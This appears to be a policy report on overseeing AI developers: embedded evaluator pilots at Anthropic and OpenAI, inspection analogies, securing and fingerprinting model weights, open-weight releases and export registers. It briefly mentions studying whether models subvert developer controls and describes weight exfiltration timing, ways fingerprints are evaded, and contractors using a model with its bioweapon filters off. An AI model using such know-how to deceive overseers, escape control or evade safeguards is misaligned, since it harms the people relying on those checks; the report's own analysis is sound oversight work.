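The sharpest criticism predates all of this work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

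The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. METR's closeness to Anthropic is a real risk, but the finding about the early-warning threshold is some evidence that METR will disagree with the company in public. METR depends on donations, though AI companies give it free access and free use of their models. Two and a half people were enough to study one question for eleven weeks, but continuous supervision of a company this size would take many more.

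### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge with one of his own. On 16 November the company named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is more limited than METR's at Anthropic, and each has a particular task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert its controls and whether anyone would notice.
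- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing the company's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

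Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who takes part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and promises to report which requests OpenAI refused.

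The ban on publishing results about internal models covers systems like the unreleased model that was one of two involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could find a similar problem early and tell the board committee but not the public.

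Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of the pilot's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule on employees' statements protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence of informants, who have often been the best way to discover what a declaration leaves out.

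Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to allow them. But he concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The published terms support his conclusion, though OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Inspectors and bank examiners

Amodei's comparison with banking shows what the AI arrangements lack. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently at the largest national banks.

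| | Who chooses and pays | What they may see | Unannounced checks | Who can edit reports | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited METR, which donors fund | Roughly what the company's own risk staff see | Staff already have access | Anthropic can remove some information | METR can publish it |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI chose them; Transluce takes no payment | What OpenAI approves for each project | No, OpenAI agrees the scope first | OpenAI can request removals | Most can publish; a board committee sees Transluce's full report |
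| IAEA inspectors | The agency, funded by its member states; a state can reject individuals | Declared material and sites, and more under an Additional Protocol | Some | Not the inspected state | The board can report the state to the UN Security Council |
| US bank examiners | The regulator, funded by fees on banks | All of a bank's books and records | Yes | Not the bank | Orders, fines, removal of managers or closure |

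A bank regulator can act on an examiner's report, which is normally secret, whereas a company that disagrees with one of METR's public reports can carry on as before unless customers, employees or lawmakers object. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings do not affect a company's decisions.

Legal power does not guarantee effective oversight either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems and had the authority to act, but did not press the bank hard enough to fix them.

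Two California bills introduced in 2025 sought to make outside checks more formal. Senate Bill 813, as introduced, proposed that the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose to apply for certification, which would help them defend themselves in court if someone sued over harm their model had caused. Assembly Bill 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state, which would also collect complaints about them.

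Under this approach, a developer that fails to get certified loses the legal protection. But a developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to pick a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a lenient certifier, but only after someone noticed the leniency. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by assigning the certifiers, and neither the IAEA nor a bank regulator lets the inspected party choose its inspectors.

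### Is verification ready for an American–Chinese agreement?

Optimists can point out that governments need not wait for a perfect system. The Oxford team notes that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. Under that treaty, American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Most of the parts in Cankaya's design already exist commercially or as prototypes, and the likely violations are large. A forbidden training run on tens of thousands of chips would leave traces in chip sales, electricity use and thousands of records, and inspectors would need to find only one of these traces. If there were enough money and both governments wanted an agreement, engineers could test a system at a single data centre while diplomats were still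 negotiating.

The record of nuclear arms control supports the sceptics. Cankaya concedes that researchers in that field spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Splitting the work between machines that each side trusts separately is a clever way around that problem, but no one has tested it against a determined intelligence service, which could practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment. The Oxford estimate of five years also depends on serious effort, which means more than a few small research groups. Negotiators would still have to agree on what counts as a violation, how to treat false alarms and what to do about military data centres.

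The two cases partly concern different agreements. A limit on the largest training runs at declared sites could start with chip counts, electricity meters and resident inspectors, and add recomputation once it is ready. Rules about what models may be used for would work only if nearly all of Cankaya's system did, so they are probably years away. Even the simpler agreement would depend on inspectors whom the host did not choose, and neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to give the other's staff the laptops and internal tools that Anthropic gave METR.

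## Can model weights be tracked once copies exist?

How well model weights can be tracked depends on who has them. A developer can account fairly well for the copies on its own servers, but even a perfect inspection of a data centre would reveal nothing about a copy running somewhere else. After a theft or leak, investigators may be able to identify a copy, but only if they find it. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can count the copies or get them back.

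### Copies in the developer's custody

A popular hosted model exists in many copies because each group of servers that answers users needs its own and the developer keeps backups. An inventory of authorised copies records where each one is and who can read it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, advises developers to keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems and to let fewer people reach them. The report identifies 38 ways to attack weights, including through unpatched software flaws and stolen passwords, according to *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

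An inventory cannot reveal copying, because the original stays in place, so the developer also needs a log of every time someone reads or moves the file. Copying weights is easier to detect than copying a cipher key, which a spy can photograph in a second, because a thief needs most of a very large file. A log entry showing that someone read the whole file at an odd hour should stand out, as long as the thief can't edit the log.

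A developer can encrypt stored copies and account for the key much as the Navy does. But the chips that run a model normally work on decrypted weights, so an attacker who controls the server can copy the decrypted weights, and changing the key afterwards would not make that copy unusable.

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Transferring it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives security staff far longer to notice. A thief can shorten this by compressing the file. It could be made 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, because the thief can accept slow decompression.

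| Speed of the connection | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |

A developer can't set the limit on outgoing data as low as its security staff would like, because answers to customers leave by the same route. An answer of 1,000 words is about 6 kilobytes, so a service that sends 2,000 of them a second needs roughly 100 megabits per second. At that speed, a terabyte of weights could leave in less than a day. The developer therefore has to set separate limits for different servers and check that the outgoing data are answers. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

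In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a limit on outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights. Two people have to authorise access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. The company designed these measures mainly to stop criminals and other attackers without a government's resources, and did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 policy requires protection against insiders too. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and cites RAND's security level 4, which is meant to stop most operations by the best state hackers. This recommendation does not show that Anthropic itself has reached that level.

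The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun to block internet connections by default and to keep some of its technology on offline computers. Outsiders can't tell from such descriptions how well the controls work.

Some of the best-known leaks began with an authorised copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Meta knew whom it had approved, but a list of recipients can't show which of them leaked the file.

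### Identifying a stolen copy

In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called miqu, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a hosted model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model and said the copy had a watermark.

A watermark is a signal that the developer builds into a model's weights or behaviour before anyone else gets a copy. If each recipient's copy has a different watermark, it serves as a serial number and can show who leaked the copy. But a watermark may make the model perform worse, and a developer can't add one to copies already released, as *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out.

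A fingerprint is a feature the model already has. A useful one must be robust, meaning it survives changes to the model, and unique, meaning it does not match unrelated models. An ordinary hash of the file is unique but not robust, because any change to the file changes the hash.

Some fingerprints are calculated directly from the weights. A thief can shuffle the rows and columns of a model's tables of numbers so that the file looks different but the model works as before. The method in *SELF* (2025) uses two mathematical properties of these tables, their singular values and eigenvalues. Singular values measure how much a table stretches its input in different directions, and shuffling does not change them. For example, the table with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and swapping the rows leaves both values the same.

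The researchers also tried to erase the fingerprint of a model with 7 billion parameters through further training designed for that purpose. The training badly damaged the model's performance before it moved the fingerprint far from the original. A thief would gain little by disguising a stolen model this way, though a cleverer attack might do less damage.

Another method compares models' internal responses to requests they refuse. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), the pattern of these responses survived further training, storage at lower precision and merging with other models, but it was vulnerable to techniques that remove a model's safety training. This is a serious weakness, since somebody who steals a model to plan attacks would probably remove its safety training first.

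Investigators may be able to send prompts to a suspected copy over the internet but not see its weights. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that make the original model consistently prefer one word or word fragment to another, then check whether the suspected copy has the same preferences. Suppose investigators test 100 preferences, and an unrelated model has an even chance of matching each one. The chance that it matches 70 or more is about 1 in 25,000, so 70 matches would be strong evidence of copying. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because models trained on similar text may share many preferences even if neither was copied from the other.

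The tests so far have used fairly small models. The benchmark in *Stemma* (2026) has 14 source models and 42 variants made from them by methods such as further training, merging and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It includes three groups of models with similar designs but different origins, which makes it a good test of whether fingerprints are unique. The largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results do not establish whether much larger models keep their fingerprints as well.

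False matches become a problem when investigators test many models. If a fingerprint test wrongly matches one unrelated model in a thousand, running it on a million public models produces about 1,000 false matches. Fingerprints are therefore much better for settling an accusation against one company than for finding an unknown thief.

All these methods need a suspect model to test, so they cannot detect stolen weights that someone runs on a private server and never lets outsiders use. Identifying one leaked copy also does not show how many others exist.

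### After the weights are public

After publishing a model, a developer can delete its own download page but not the copies on other people's computers. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, but people who already had copies could still share them elsewhere. Hosting platforms can make a dangerous model harder to find, which may deter casual users, but a determined user can still get the model if someone shares a remaining copy.

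The most useful checks therefore come before release. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Two government institutes, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, tested the model's hacking skills and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed, K3 failed to run code of its choice in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the comparison models that were best at hacking succeeded in an average of 20. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

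Moonshot then published the weights. Neither government had the power to stop a Chinese company from doing so. Staged release gives outsiders time to find problems, but the developer still decides whether to act on them.

Moonshot took more precautions with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cybersecurity material from the later stages of training and from the reinforcement learning exercises, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. It launched the hosted service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were public.

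*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending what freely available models could do. By its own figures it succeeded, since the version with the hacking material left in would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one did not. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. Removing the obvious hacking material apparently left most of the skill in place, perhaps because a model that is good at writing software is also good at finding flaws in it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train the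 model on hacking material again.

Governments could still put conditions on the computing power that a large open model needs. At one byte each, K3's 2.78 trillion parameters would need the memory of at least 20 H200 chips, which most people would have to rent. A law could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent that many chips and to cut off those who use them for attacks. The law would not affect people who own enough chips, rent them in a country without such a law or use a smaller model.

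The case for open release is also substantial. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) argues that open models give poorer countries and small innovators advanced tools they can afford. Xinhua is a state news agency promoting Chinese products, but the point about cost is reasonable. Users can also run an open model on their own machines without sending confidential data to the developer, and independent researchers can examine it in detail. The experiments in *SELF* and *Stemma* used open models. Although many users benefit, the worst harm might come from only a few, so a developer can't judge a release by the average user.

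### Licences and registers

The United States briefly planned to require export licences for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted published weights. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would withdraw the rule. The department formally repealed it only in November 2026, in a rule on chips in overseas data centres, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). That document confirms that the department never enforced the earlier rule, so there is no evidence of how licensing would have worked.

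China has gone further by requiring companies to register before they export any of 23 AI technologies, including large models. The requirement took effect on 16 October 2026 under MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by the commerce and science ministries. It applies to sales of the technology and licences to use it abroad, and lasts until the ministries finish revising their list of restricted exports. Companies must give details of the recipient, country, intended use and expected value.

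*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that both companies have registered for open release and for licensing abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Registering before release is sensible because the announcement exempts technology that is already public, and registering after that point would achieve little. If a company licenses a model to one foreign customer, the register shows who received it. Anyone could obtain a copy of an openly released model, so officials learn that the company plans to release it but not who has copies.

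A separate Chinese system covers public services that could influence public opinion. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services with the national regulator and registered 955 applications built on those services with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)). Each application must display the name and filing number of the model it uses. This helps officials identify the model behind a public service, but the register does not include people who download weights for private use.

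### Access without a copy

A developer that hosts a model can log requests, limit their number and close accounts, but it can do none of this for a copy that somebody else holds. China's export registration reflects this difference. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said the proposed controls would not cover people abroad who use Chinese models through websites and apps.

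Access to a hosted model can end quickly, as the United States showed in June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, said the company was complying but disagreed with withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people over what it considered a narrow flaw.

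Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocked access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed such checks (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The Commerce Department lifted the export restriction 18 days later, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

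The episode gives supporters of open models a good argument that customers should not depend on a service that one government can switch off overnight. It also shows that a hosted model can be withdrawn, which nobody can do with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the flaw had been as dangerous as the government feared, withdrawing Fable would have stopped further misuse of the hosted model.

People who obtain account credentials can misuse a hosted model without taking its weights. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained a key to its models and were using them without permission, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic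 contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access route had been open for several weeks and the company discovered the misuse only through the tip. For Fable, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for such abuse, but the logs help only if somebody recognises it.

A customer can also save a hosted model's answers and train another model on them. The American government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic can close the accounts of customers it suspects, but it can't take back answers they have saved. The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Fable's filters had kept most hacking advice out of those answers. If so, the protection did not last long, because by October K3.1 Pro had raised Moonshot's score on its own hacking test from 33.3% to 81%, even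 with the cybersecurity material removed.
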